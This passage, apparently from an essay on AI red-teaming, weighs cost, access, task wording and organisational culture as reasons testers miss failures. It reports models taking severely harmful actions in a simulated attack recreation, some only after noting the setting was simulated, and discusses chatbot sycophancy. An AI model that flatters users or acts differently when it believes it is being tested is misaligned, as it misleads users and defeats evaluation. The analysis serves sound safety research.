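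METR has much better terms for its investigation of the intrusions. Its agreement with Anthropic initially lasts eight weeks and gives it wide access to records and employees, who may share confidential information. If METR finds important failures that it couldn't have found from a written report, it will be because of better access, since the organisation's culture will hardly have changed in the meantime.

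Cost is the most likely explanation for much of the neglect of thinly spread harm. Grading 3,800 answers from each of two versions would take about 250 hours at two minutes an answer, so it wouldn't be worth a bounty hunter's time for a few hundred dollars. AI can now do much of the grading, though someone still has to check its grades. If companies still don't look for such harm once grading is cheap, culture will be a more convincing explanation.

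Other failures are hard to measure no matter how much effort testers put in. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 attack in a simulation, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. But the newer models acted only after saying that their surroundings were simulated, which was true. Nobody knows how often they would do the same to a real company, and testers with a completely different outlook would have just as much trouble finding out.

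Culture is most convincing as an explanation when people didn't look for a failure even though looking would have been cheap, legal and fairly easy. The forty smart-home papers fit best. OpenAI's lack of a sycophancy test fits fairly well, because the company's published principles already discouraged sycophancy and it could start adding tests soon after the failure. Even in OpenAI's case, it's difficult to separate the effect of a security team's focus on malicious users from that of a product team's wish to please customers.

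The wording of the task is another possible cause, and the easiest to change. Feffer and colleagues showed that instructions alone affect what an AI attacker finds. An organiser could ask one group of experienced red-teamers to make a chatbot misbehave, and a similar group to find ways it might harm a trusting user who never tries to trick it. If the second group found flattery and bad advice that the first missed, that would be a good reason to rewrite the brief before replacing the team.
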